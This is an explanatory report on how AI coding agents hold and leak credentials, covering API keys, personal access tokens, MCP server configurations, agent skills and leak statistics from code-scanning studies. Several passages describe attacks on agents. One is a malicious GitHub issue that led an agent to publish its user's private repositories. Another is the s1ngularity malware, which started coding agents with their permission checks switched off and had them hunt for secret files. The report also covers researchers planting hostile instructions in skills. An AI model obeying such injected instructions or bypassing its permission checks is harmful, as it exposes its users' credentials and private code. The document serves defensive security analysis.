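# Credential Security for AI Agents: What Machine Identity Failures Predict

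## What credentials AI agents hold and how they work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out, such as opening a file, running a command or calling a web service. Most services that hold anything valuable require a login. People log in with passwords or passkeys, while software uses a machine identity, which is an account or key that lets a program use a service with no person at the keyboard (security vendors often say "non-human identity"). A credential is whatever the program presents to prove its identity, such as an API key, token, password or certificate. Companies have given such credentials to backup scripts, build servers and web applications for decades, and now give them to agents too.

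A login involves two checks that people often confuse: authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides whether that caller may do what it requested. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the two because they fail differently. An agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority for its request. They add that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, which another part of the system must approve or reject.

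### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix an invoicing program that charges some customers the wrong tax. The agent reads the bug report in the company's issue tracker, reads the code, queries the database for a few of the incorrect invoices, writes a fix and pushes it to a new branch on the code host for a colleague to review.

The agent depends on the model, so it calls the model provider's API throughout its work, using an API key. An API key is a long random string that the provider ties to a paying account. The program attaches the key to each request, and anyone else who attaches it can use the same service and charge it to that account. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that an agent that goes wrong can send a third party the key it needs to run.

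For the code, the agent uses a personal access token, a string that a user generates to let programs act on her account. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* likens these tokens to passwords and warns that the older "classic" kind can access every repository the user can reach in her organizations, plus all her personal ones. GitHub (2022) introduced a "fine-grained" kind that a developer can limit to chosen repositories and permissions, but it kept the classic kind, and a few of its API endpoints still accept only classic tokens. So an agent that needs one repository to fix a tax bug may well have access to all of them. The agent uses the same token to push its branch. Authentication works the same way as for the read, but authorization differs because the push requires write permission.

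The database has no information about the developer. The agent logs in with the password of a service account, which belongs to a program. Stricter setups replace the password with a certificate, which is a signed document that ties a name to a public key. The program keeps the matching private key secret.

The issue tracker uses OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program part of their access. The developer logs in on the tracker's own page and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The agent's software then receives an access token, which typically expires within hours, and often a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be used to get new access tokens. The scopes are coarse; Surapani and colleagues give the example of one that allows sending email but doesn't restrict the recipient or the task.

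| Step | Credential | Whose access it carries | Does a stolen copy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the model | API key | The company's account with the provider | Yes, until someone revokes it |
| Read the code, push the branch | Personal access token | The developer's | Yes, until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Read the bug report | OAuth access and refresh tokens | The part the developer approved | Usually; the access token only briefly |
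| Query the database | Service account password | The invoicing program's | Yes, until someone changes it |
| Query the database (stricter setup) | Certificate and private key | The invoicing program's | Only if the thief also has the private key |

Apart from the certificate, these are normally bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. With a key-bound credential, the service sends a fresh challenge and the program signs it with its private key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing reusable. An extension called DPoP similarly binds OAuth tokens to a key, making a stolen token useless without that key.

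The distinction between bearer secrets and signing keys is not always clear. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) counts the SSH keys on developers' laptops as bearer secrets, although an SSH login works by signature. The classification is fair because a private key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as a password. Binding a credential to a key helps to the extent that the key cannot leave the machine, so Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in security hardware, though nobody has fully built this design yet. A signature also doesn't show why an agent made a request, and an agent that has been tricked can still produce a valid one.

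### MCP servers and agent skills

The agent doesn't need its own code for working with issue trackers or databases. It can rely on an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how the server registers its tools with plain-language descriptions, the model picks a tool based on its description, and the server carries out the call. Because the server makes the call, it needs the credential. A local server runs as a subprocess on the user's machine. A remote server runs on the network and requires a second login, to the server itself.

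The protocol's first version required no authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth for them, but by then developers already had sample servers to copy. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that almost all the early samples used the simplest credentials available, such as classic personal access tokens for GitHub and a username and password for the Postgres database. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) gives another reason for using such credentials: many of the services behind these servers do not support OAuth, so the tool has to ask for an API key.

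Skverer estimated that about 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. These figures are now widely cited in the literature on agent security. A static credential keeps working until someone revokes it, or for months or years. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents and released a tool for this problem in the post that reported the figures, so the method deserves scrutiny.

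The figures come from 5,205 GitHub repositories, which Ganesan and others describe as servers. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server, which leaves some 3,600 to 3,800. Skverer collected them through GitHub's search interface, favoring those with many stars, and had a language model classify each one from its README file alone. The study therefore shows what kind of credential a server's instructions ask for, but not how old anyone's key is. The claim that owners rarely rotate these keys is Skverer's own interpretation.

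The classifier labeled another 26.4% of servers "unknown". Together with the static and OAuth shares, these make up 87.9% of servers, which is the 88% that need credentials. The true static share could therefore be anywhere from 53% to 79%, and the OAuth share from 8.5% to 35%, even if every other classification was correct. Among servers whose credential type was identified, about 86% used static credentials.

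Later academic measurements are more mixed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used internet-wide search engines to find candidates, sent each one an MCP handshake and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% took a static token or key, so OAuth was slightly more common than static credentials among servers that required a login. But Zhou and colleagues recorded how an agent logs in to the server, whereas Skverer looked at what the server presents to the service behind it, and a server that handles one well may handle the other badly. The unauthenticated servers were mostly tests and demonstrations, though one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth.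 Depending on the measurement, static credentials make up between half and nearly nine-tenths of identifiable credentials. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth servers closely and found at least one flaw in every one, so using OAuth does not guarantee good practice.

Agents also gain abilities through agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts. Microsoft says of OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, that installing a skill "is basically installing privileged code". A skill usually brings no credential of its own but runs in an environment that already holds credentials.

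### The life of a credential

Most ways a credential can fail are tied to a specific stage of its lifecycle, and the database password from the bug fix goes through every stage.

When a credential is issued, an administrator creates the service account and sets its permissions. Excess privilege starts at this stage, when the account gets permissions that its task does not need, such as the right to delete invoices as well as read them. This is also when an account can be left without an owner. *AI Identity* (2026) reports an industry group's advice that every machine identity should have an owner of record in an authoritative registry.

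Next, someone stores the password in a configuration file, an environment variable (a named value that the operating system hands to a running program) or an encrypted vault. Credentials leak at this stage through code, configuration files and developer machines. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many agent frameworks guide developers toward unencrypted environment variables. Another company may also store the credentials. Okta's *Threat Research* describes how Microsoft's Security Copilot keeps customers' passwords, API keys and OAuth secrets for its plugins on Microsoft's servers.

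The program uses the password by sending it to the database. Ordinary software does this the same way every time, but an agent may also print the password into its context (the running text that the model reads and writes) or pass it to a tool that does not need it.

Revocation makes a credential stop working before it expires, and rotation replaces a credential with a new one and revokes the old. A delay in either lengthens the exposure window, which is the time during which a leaked credential still works. An employee's departure is one occasion for revoking access, but Surapani and colleagues list many more for agents, including the end of a task, a change of model, the removal of a tool and a detected prompt injection. They also describe a failure that can happen at any stage. An agent that its owners approved to read a calendar may later gain a tool for email or payments, which expands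 what it can access even though nobody has deployed new code.

The account should be retired, or closed, once the invoicing program no longer needs it. If nobody closes it, it becomes a dormant account, which still works but has not been used for a stated period. If the people responsible for it leave before closing it, it is an orphaned account. GitHub automatically deletes personal access tokens that go unused for a year, but unused database passwords usually aren't deleted automatically.

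Retirement is also the stage that companies have planned least for their agents. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey by the software company Postman of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the organizations had agents calling their APIs in production. About four in ten respondents had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents, and three in ten had their agents use the same credentials as ordinary API clients. Around a third of companies gave each agent its own identity. Fewer than a quarter kept a list of their agents, and 9% had a process for retiring one.

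Postman also has a commercial interest in the subject, and Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, promotes Passport, the company's product for governing agents' access to APIs. The 9% figure may sound worse than it is, because most of the organizations had no agents in production to retire. The result for companies that design their APIs before the software around them is harder to discount. They were more likely than others to list their agents, name owners and issue separate identities, yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of other companies. They run more agents, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

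### How far the older record applies

Nobody has years of data on agents' credentials. The case for using the record of machine identities is that little about how credentials work has changed. A build script in 2015 might have held any of the credentials used in the bug fix, and the code host and the database run the same checks whichever program is calling. The people handling the credentials are the same too. Ganesan observes that coding agents in practice inherit whatever is already in the developer's environment, so if a developer left a token in a plaintext file before she had an agent, the agent can now read it. If carelessness in storing and retiring credentials produced the old failure rates, there is no obvious reason for the rates to be lower for agents.

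There are reasons for them to rise. Ganesan names three properties that set agents apart from human developers, but these properties do not all distinguish agents equally well from ordinary software.

Agents read untrusted text and may act on it. In a prompt injection, an agent obeys an instruction hidden in text it was supposed to treat as data. For example, a bug report might quote a customer's email that tells the agent to paste private code into a public comment. The model receives that line in the same stream as the developer's request, and Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not enforce any boundary between the two. Ganesan recounts a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents, using one token that covered them all. Because the attacker never had to steal the token, even accurate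 counts of leaked credentials miss this kind of failure, and any estimate for agents has to add it separately.

Agents also start subprocesses when they run tests, install packages or execute the scripts inside skills. A subprocess normally inherits its parent's environment variables, and 79% of the MCP servers in Skverer's study that take API keys get them from environment variables. The agent's own safeguards do not monitor what the subprocess does. Build servers have had this weakness for years, but they run commands that someone wrote in advance, while an agent decides which commands to run as it works.

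Finally, agents, like every service account, act without a person checking each step, and the old data already reflect that. But with ordinary software, a programmer wrote the sequence of actions in advance, and usually a colleague read it before it ran. The agent produces its database queries as it works, and they have already run by the time the colleague opens the branch to review the tax fix.

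## Leaks through code, configuration files and developer machines

If the agent's tax fix includes a file that contains the database password, pushing the commit copies the password to the code host. Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, keeps the password in the repository's history even if the next commit deletes it. In a public repository, anyone can read that history. Researchers know more about this kind of leak than about any other because they can scan public code without asking permission.

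Many of these leaks are accidents. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), an annual report from a company that sells secret scanning, describes a developer's first commit to a new project. One command added all 21,986 files in the folder, including a log of typed commands that contained GitHub tokens. According to GitHub, developers also expose credentials on purpose, for convenience, and underestimate the risk of doing so in private code.

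### How scanners find secrets

A scanner searches files for credentials, which the industry calls secrets. The simplest scanners look for known key formats. An Amazon access key ID, for example, is the letters AKIA followed by 16 capitals or digits, and ordinary text almost never matches that pattern by chance. But passwords have no set format, and only some providers use distinctive formats for their keys. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) surveyed about 50 popular services and found such formats on 11 platforms.

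Other scanners test for randomness, because machine-made keys are random, unlike words. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up. A string of eight identical characters scores 0 bits, and one of eight different characters scores 3. The word "password" repeats only its s and scores 2.75, so on short strings the test barely separates a random key from a weak password. It works better on long strings, but it also flags file checksums and other random-looking values that aren't credentials. Meli and colleagues used entropy only to filter out false matches. They dropped any string whose entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for its key type, along with strings that contained common words or runs such as "AAAA" and "ABCD".

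To catch passwords, a scanner has to examine the surrounding code. A short string assigned to a variable named db_password is probably a password, while the same string in a list of invoice categories is not. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that format patterns raised too many false alarms for passwords, so GitHub has a language model judge how and where the code uses a string. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a further step, in which a model reviews candidates before GitHub sends an alert. Context can also mislead, since a password under an uninformative name looks harmless and a realistic dummy in a test file looks like a leak.

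The most convincing test is a live check, in which the scanner sends the credential to the service and sees whether the service accepts it. A live check proves that a key works at that moment, but not that it gives access to anything important. It is often impossible, for example when a password appears without the address of its server or when the database sits behind a firewall. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 46% of the secrets it rates critical have no live check. A live check also requires using someone else's credential, which Meli and colleagues refused to do even once because a single call might cost the owner money.

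*Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) tested secret scanners on 1.8 million files from GitHub and two other platforms. On the GitHub files, 61% of the alerts from Gitleaks, the best of six existing tools, were real secrets. Its combined score for precision and recall implies that it found about 57% of the real secrets. The paper's own tool, KeySentinel, adds semantic analysis and machine learning to format patterns. It reached 91% precision and found 82% of the secrets across all three platforms. The true detection rates are probably lower, because the study's list of real secrets came from what the six existing tools had flagged and so omits any secret that all six missed. Counts of leaked credentials therefore include some false alarms and omit a larger, unknown number of real leaks.

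### Counting the leaks

Meli and colleagues carried out the first large study of leaks on GitHub. For almost six months from October 2017, they queried GitHub's search interface every half hour, which caught new files nearly as soon as developers published them. These queries found a median of 1,793 unique keys a day. They also searched a snapshot of 2.3 billion files from openly licensed repositories. Together the two sources yielded 201,642 distinct keys, and only about 3.5% of them appeared in both.

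A genuine key can be harmless, like a sample key in a test. So members of the team examined 240 keys in context, half of them Amazon keys and half RSA private keys, and estimated that 89% of the whole collection was sensitive. The estimate assumes that Amazon keys are representative of all other API keys. Nobody tried the keys, so it is unknown how many worked. Some keys are useless without a second value that has no recognizable format, but requiring both offers little protection. In the files from the search interface, the second value appeared within five lines of the first at least 80% of the time.

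GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% from 2024. That is about 78,000 a day, far more than Meli and colleagues reported, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because GitGuardian also counted passwords and other secrets without a fixed format.

Leaks have grown recently mostly because there is more code. According to GitGuardian, public commits rose by 43% in 2025, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitHub's own data show a similar pattern. *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the number of public pushes that GitHub screened grew 2.84-fold and the number containing credentials grew 2.59-fold. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes with secrets, although it counted only the key formats it recognizes. This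 steady rate matters more for agents than the totals do, because if leaks per commit stay constant, a company whose agents triple its output of code should expect about three times as many leaks.

Leaks of AI service credentials are growing faster than leaks of other secrets. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked AI service credentials in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, though they made up only 4.5% of the secrets it found. Some of the steepest increases were for services that let agents search and read the web. The number of leaked keys grew more than 13-fold for Brave Search and about ninefold for Firecrawl. Keys from new companies are easier to miss because it takes time to update scanners to recognize their formats. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in one year. It added 105 detectors during 2025, many for AI services, so better detection may explain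 part of the rise.

The invoicing program's code is probably in an internal repository. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. The previous edition of its report describes the private sample as anonymized customer data, and companies that buy a secret scanner may not be typical. The public figure also depends heavily on the sample, since many public repositories are small personal projects with no production database to log in to. KeySentinel found secrets in about 25% of 4,280 repositories drawn from the most popular on GitHub. If the invoicing repository resembles those of GitGuardian's customers, the agent has roughly a one-in-three chance of coming across a credential that nobody meant to give it.

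Cleaning up old code is slow even for specialists. GitHub took nine months to clear the open alerts in its own repositories. Even a full cleanup would miss some leaks, as GitGuardian reports that 28% of its customers' incidents arose entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. So the bug report the agent reads could contain a password that someone pasted there while troubleshooting.

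### Why the totals disagree

Published totals differ widely, even for the same year.

| Count of leaked secrets | Publisher | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | GitHub | First eight weeks of 2024 | Public repositories |
| Over 39 million | GitHub | 2024 | "Across GitHub" |
| 23.8 million | GitGuardian, 2025 edition | 2024 | Public repositories |
| About 21 million | GitGuardian, 2026 edition | 2024 | Public repositories, with a stricter filter |
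| 28.6 million | GitGuardian, 2026 edition | 2025 | Public repositories, with a stricter filter |
| One every two seconds (about 16 million a year) | GitHub | 2026 | Publicly visible code |

GitGuardian's two figures for public activity in 2024 differ because the company revised its count. For the 2026 edition, it improved the model that discards false alarms and reran it on every year back to 2021, which removed about 2.4 million secrets from the 2024 total. Comparing the new figure for 2025 with the old one for 2024 gives an increase of 21%, instead of the 34% obtained with the revised 2024 figure.

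GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) reported just over a million leaks in public repositories in eight weeks. That pace would give about 6.5 million a year, a sixth of GitHub's full-year total of 39 million. The larger figure probably includes private repositories, where secrets are more common, but GitHub describes its scope only as "across GitHub". A change in what GitHub's scanner could detect may also have contributed to the difference. The 39 million is therefore a poor benchmark for GitGuardian's public counts, and dividing it by the number of public commits would give a meaningless rate.

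### Commits that Claude Code helped write

GitGuardian has also tried to measure whether coding agents make leaks more likely. In its 2025 report, it said that repositories using GitHub's Copilot assistant leaked secrets at a 40% higher rate. For its 2026 report, it examined commits that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. It counted 22 such commits in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. Their leak rate over the year was 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

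GitGuardian describes these rates as the share of commits that contained a credential. But dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%, so a commit with five keys probably counts five times. The 3.2% conflicts with the monthly figures, which peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average cannot be higher than the highest month, so GitGuardian must have counted differently for the two. The monthly series is the better guide to change over time. It fell from 31 per 1,000 in August, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits, to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as the human-only rate.

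Much of the August gap may come from commit size. From April onward, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as the average human one, and so more places for a key. If that ratio held in August, Claude Code's leak rate per line was only about 1.2 times the human rate. How sizes changed later is unclear, because GitGuardian writes both that they had evened out by the end of the year and that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger. If sizes evened out, smaller commits may explain much of the fall in leaks, but if Claude Code's commits stayed larger, they were leaking less per line than human ones by December.

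GitGuardian argues that the leaks reflect human decisions, because a developer controls the commit and can ignore a warning or tell the agent to include a key. Commit records can't confirm or refute this, because Claude Code can run the commit command itself under the developer's name, and the records don't show whether the agent or the developer put the key in the file. The human-only group also includes some AI-assisted code, because GitGuardian identifies AI assistance from commit metadata and counts code as human when the assistant leaves no trace there. This could hide part of a real difference between the groups. The developers in the two groups probably differ too. More than half of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year, and beginners may be both more likely to rely on an agent and more likely to publish a key.

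GitGuardian connects the decline with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, but the leak rate had already peaked in July and August. The agent also had far more users by December, who may have been more careful or worked on different kinds of projects. Whatever its cause, the convergence is good evidence that agent-assisted commits need not leak more often than others. GitHub's figures are consistent with this. The share of public pushes with recognizable secrets did not rise detectably through mid-2026, although agents were writing far more of the code by then.

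### Keys in MCP configuration files

Agents also bring a new kind of file into repositories. The software that runs an agent typically starts its MCP servers from a configuration file that lists each server's command and settings, and developers often keep that file with the project's code. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when the company found them. Google API keys made up 19% of the working secrets, and PostgreSQL connection strings, which contain a database's address, username and password, made up 14%.

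Setup guides encourage this habit. GitGuardian points out that instructions for popular servers show the API key in the configuration file, either as part of the startup command or in a list of environment variables. Examples for Postgres include the full connection string. Skverer found that most MCP servers with API keys read them from environment variables, but this is less reassuring because the variable may get its value from a file that the developer is about to commit.

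The same thing happens with Docker images, which are packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run. When GitGuardian scanned 15 million public images for its 2025 edition, 65% of the leaks it found were in the instructions that set environment variables. A developer who moves a password out of the code and into an environment variable may therefore still publish it in the image.

The MCP files account for less than 0.1% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025. Calculating a leak rate would also require the number of configuration files it searched. Individual cases show how much one such leak can expose. A few days after the agent program OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in the public workspaces of OpenClaw users. One was a token that gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another gave full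 control of a financial startup's server cluster.

### Push protection and the half-million working credentials

GitHub now blocks some leaks before they happen, using a feature called push protection. Since February 29, 2024, it has by default scanned every push to a public repository and rejected the push if it finds any of more than 200 types of token. The developer can remove the token and try again, or override the block with a few clicks by saying that the token is only for testing or that they will fix the problem later. Private repositories get the feature only on a paid plan.

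Truffle Security, another seller of secret scanning, searched The Stack v3 for leaked credentials. This dataset is a copy of 224 million public repositories made for training language models, with a cutoff of August 2025. In July 2026 the company tried each credential on the service that had issued it, and 543,699 distinct credentials still worked (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). Of these, 199,843, or 36.8%, dated from after push protection became the default. News reports in October 2026 suggested that push protection was failing. Two days after Truffle Security published its figures, Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, wrote that nearly half of the credentials had leaked after GitHub enabled push protections, well above the 36.8% that the figures support.

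Even the lower figure is a poor measure of push protection. Truffle Security dated each leak by the last edit to the file, so a key that leaked in 2022 counts as a 2025 leak if someone changed another line of the file in 2025. Owners have also had more time to revoke older keys, so recent leaks make up a larger share of the credentials that still work. The same bias affects Truffle Security's claim that leak density "has never been higher". It found 3.72 working credentials per million files last edited in 2014 and 11.62 per million in 2025, but the figure could rise like this even if developers had always leaked credentials at the same rate.

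Comparing key types gives better evidence of push protection's effect. Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026) also reports Truffle Security's finding that the rate at which the blocked types reached public code fell by about 53% in the 12 months around the rollout. GitGuardian's 2025 edition describes a sharp drop in leaked OpenAI keys, which have a fixed prefix, but no significant drop for MongoDB or MySQL credentials. If greater care by developers were the only cause, leaks of all these types should have fallen, so push protection seems to work well on the credentials it recognizes.

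Of the working credentials that Truffle Security found, 51.8% were of types that GitHub does not block by default, including 51,067 MongoDB connection strings. GitHub can detect Google API keys but does not block them, because Google's Maps keys, which developers are supposed to put in web pages, have the same prefix as its Gemini keys, which a thief can use to run up the owner's AI bill. GitHub does not block private keys by default either. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 working private keys for GitHub Apps, which are integrations that log in to GitHub by themselves, and that some of the keys had administrator access. Across all the types of secret that GitHub can detect, push protection stops about 30% before they enter a repository's history, according to Pogorelec.

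In October 2026, GitHub announced a small, fast model that examines the surrounding code during a push and can catch passwords with no fixed format. GitHub says this could more than double the number of secrets it blocks. The model is only for organizations on certain paid plans, so most public repositories will still lack this protection. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* describes an earlier check, in which a coding agent can scan its own changes through GitHub's MCP server before committing them.

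Push protection only helps before a key becomes public. After that, the key has to be revoked, which depends on who issued it. Linuxiac reports that only one of the 101,886 leaked npm tokens in the study still worked, compared with 88% of the PostgreSQL connection strings, which usually have no central issuer that could cancel them. The credentials in the tax fix differ in the same way. If the agent commits its GitHub token to a public repository, GitHub will probably block the push, and it can revoke the token if the push gets through. The database password is likely to go unnoticed and keep working until someone at the company changes it.

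### Secrets on developers' machines

Scanning code when developers push it doesn't help if a thief takes credentials directly from their machines. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, in an attack known as s1ngularity. The malware ran as soon as someone installed the package, collected keys and tokens, and posted them in public repositories under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, started them with their permission checks switched off, and prompted them to list files likely to contain valuable data. An agent can thus help a thief find credentials that the developer never gave the agent.

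Another attack through JavaScript packages, Shai-Hulud 2, provided the first large sample of what such machines hold. The malware searched each machine as soon as the package was on it. GitGuardian later rescanned the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build outputs and tool caches, so a developer who deletes a key from one file will usually leave other copies behind.

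GitGuardian reports on its website that 44% of the machines held more than 10 secrets, but gives a figure of about 30% in the full report. The published histogram supports 44%, and shows that about 29% held more than 20. These counts must include duplicates, because the bars add up to at least 125,000 secrets, nearly four times the number of unique ones. At eight copies per secret, a machine with more than 10 may hold only two distinct credentials. Build servers, which test and package code automatically, made up 59% of the machines, although GitGuardian presents the data as a picture of the developer's workstation. The sample includes only machines that installed an infected package, so the findings apply mainly to JavaScript projects.

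GitHub tokens were the largest group of working secrets. GitGuardian lists 581 personal access tokens and, separately, 104 fine-grained ones. The separate entry implies that the 581 are classic tokens, which can open every repository their owner can access. If so, about 85% of the stolen personal access tokens were of that type.

Agents that install packages as they work can trigger such an attack themselves, and they also leave new files behind. The malware did not reach the folders where agents store their memory or the caches of code editors, and GitGuardian believes the real number of secrets on such machines is almost certainly higher.

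## Leaks through the agent's own context and tools

Repository scanners find only passwords saved in files, but an agent can leak a password that was never saved in one. Suppose the coding agent runs the invoicing program's test script to check its tax fix. A developer debugging a failed login once added a line to the script that prints the database's connection string, including the password, and nobody removed it. The line did little harm when only people ran the script, because the password appeared on their own screens and scrolled away.

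When the agent runs the script, the framework (the ordinary software around the model) captures everything the script prints, including the password, because the model needs the output to choose its next step. The framework adds the output to the context and sends the context to the model provider with the next request. The password has now left the company without an attack, and without any line in the script that sends it to the provider. Ordinary programs log passwords too, but they don't read their own logs and decide what to do with the contents. The model does read the output, and it may then repeat the password in a summary for the developer, a comment on the issue tracker or a call to another tool.

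Copies of credentials also build up as the agent works. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists conversation history, execution logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages among the places that can hold them. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), repository scanning misses such leaks partly because some of this output disappears before anyone could scan it.

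Agents can also leave lasting copies of credentials, some of which become public. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a shell command. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), when a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the approval in a settings file, which may then contain any password that was in the command. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in git history, shared settings files and stored chat transcripts.

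An agent may also read secrets that no script prints. In a small test reported on a personal blog, Roleke planted realistic secrets in six projects and recorded every message that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent to their providers. When asked to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. That request encourages an agent to open configuration files, so the rate should be lower for a tax fix. Sending a secret to the provider also does not by itself give it to an attacker.

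The risk grows when several agents share a context. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) gives the chance that at least one later agent repeats a secret as P = 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the chance that agent j repeats it. If each of three later agents has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In the paper's test with four agents and no defense, 71.2% of tasks leaked a secret. All 2,000 tasks were adversarial, so this is not a rate for everyday work. But the rate was similar under low-pressure prompts (70.4%) and high-pressure prompts (73.5%), which suggests that access to a shared context accounted for much of the leakage.

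### Agent skills that print keys

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) measured such leaks in skills from SkillsMP, a large marketplace for agent skills. The study tested a random tenth of the 170,226 skills listed there on February 12, 2026.

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Code or instructions contain credential-related terms | 8,679 |
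| Automated analysis finds suspicious handling | 3,156 |
| Skill shows a sign of leakage when run | 1,427 |
| Reviewers confirm a problem | 520 |

The automated analysis looked for code that passes a credential to a function that prints it, writes it to a file or sends it over the network. In the written instructions, it looked for credential terms near verbs such as "send" or "log", and for typical prompt injection phrases. The team then ran each of the 3,156 remaining skills with Claude Code in an isolated container with uniquely marked fake credentials, so that a leak could be traced to one skill. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted malicious instruction. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of leaking in at least two of the ordinary runs or one of the hostile ones.

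Finally, three reviewers compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills that sent credentials only where their documentation said they would and where they needed to, as any program does when it logs in. They classed 437 others as careless and 83 as malicious. These 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues.

Debug output was by far the most common fault. It accounts for most of the 1,007 issues in a category called information exposure, which makes up 73.5% of the 1,371 issues in careless skills and 59% of all 1,708 issues. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the longer-lasting refresh token, so the framework placed both in the model's context.

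Another 249 issues were credentials written directly into skills' files. The commit history of 72% of the affected skills showed signs of AI assistance, and Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the habit. The 72% can't support that without the same figure for skills that have no such credentials, since AI may have helped write most of those too.

Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exploitable because they leaked a credential while running. The other 54 only had credentials in their source code. The researchers write that the 466 leaked "during normal execution", but by their own classification, 237 of the 520 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and leaked the credential when exposed to the planted instruction. So at most 283 skills, or 54%, leaked regularly in ordinary use. The test for "exploitable" was also only whether a fake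 credential reached an output the researchers were monitoring. To steal a real key from an agent's context, an attacker would still need a way to reach it, such as a prompt injection or access to the transcripts.

Deleting a leaked key from a skill did not delete it from other users' forks, which are independent copies of the repository. Chen and colleagues report that owners removed credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. (The paper also says that owners fixed 91.6% of such cases, which would be about 98 of the 107.) A key left in a fork is harmless if the owner has revoked it.

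The 520 skills are 3.1% of the sample, with a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points either way. At that rate, roughly 5,200 skills would be affected across SkillsMP as a whole. Many skills never handle a credential, and the rate among those that mention one is 6%.

The 3.1% counts every listed skill once, whether one person installed it or 100,000 did, so it is not the chance that a given agent will leak a key. A user who picked ten skills at random would have about a 27% chance of getting at least one affected skill, but people don't pick at random, and nobody has measured whether popular skills are safer. The real share of leaky skills may also be higher, because the code analysis couldn't follow a key once the program copied it to another variable, and each sandbox run ended after two minutes.

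### Risky code in MCP servers

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) found a higher rate among MCP servers, using a looser standard of proof. It analyzed the code of 10,655 servers without running them. It traced sensitive values, such as keys and email addresses, to places where they could escape, including logs, outgoing requests and the results that tools return to the model. It flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%, for potential leaks in their code, but did not observe any thefts.

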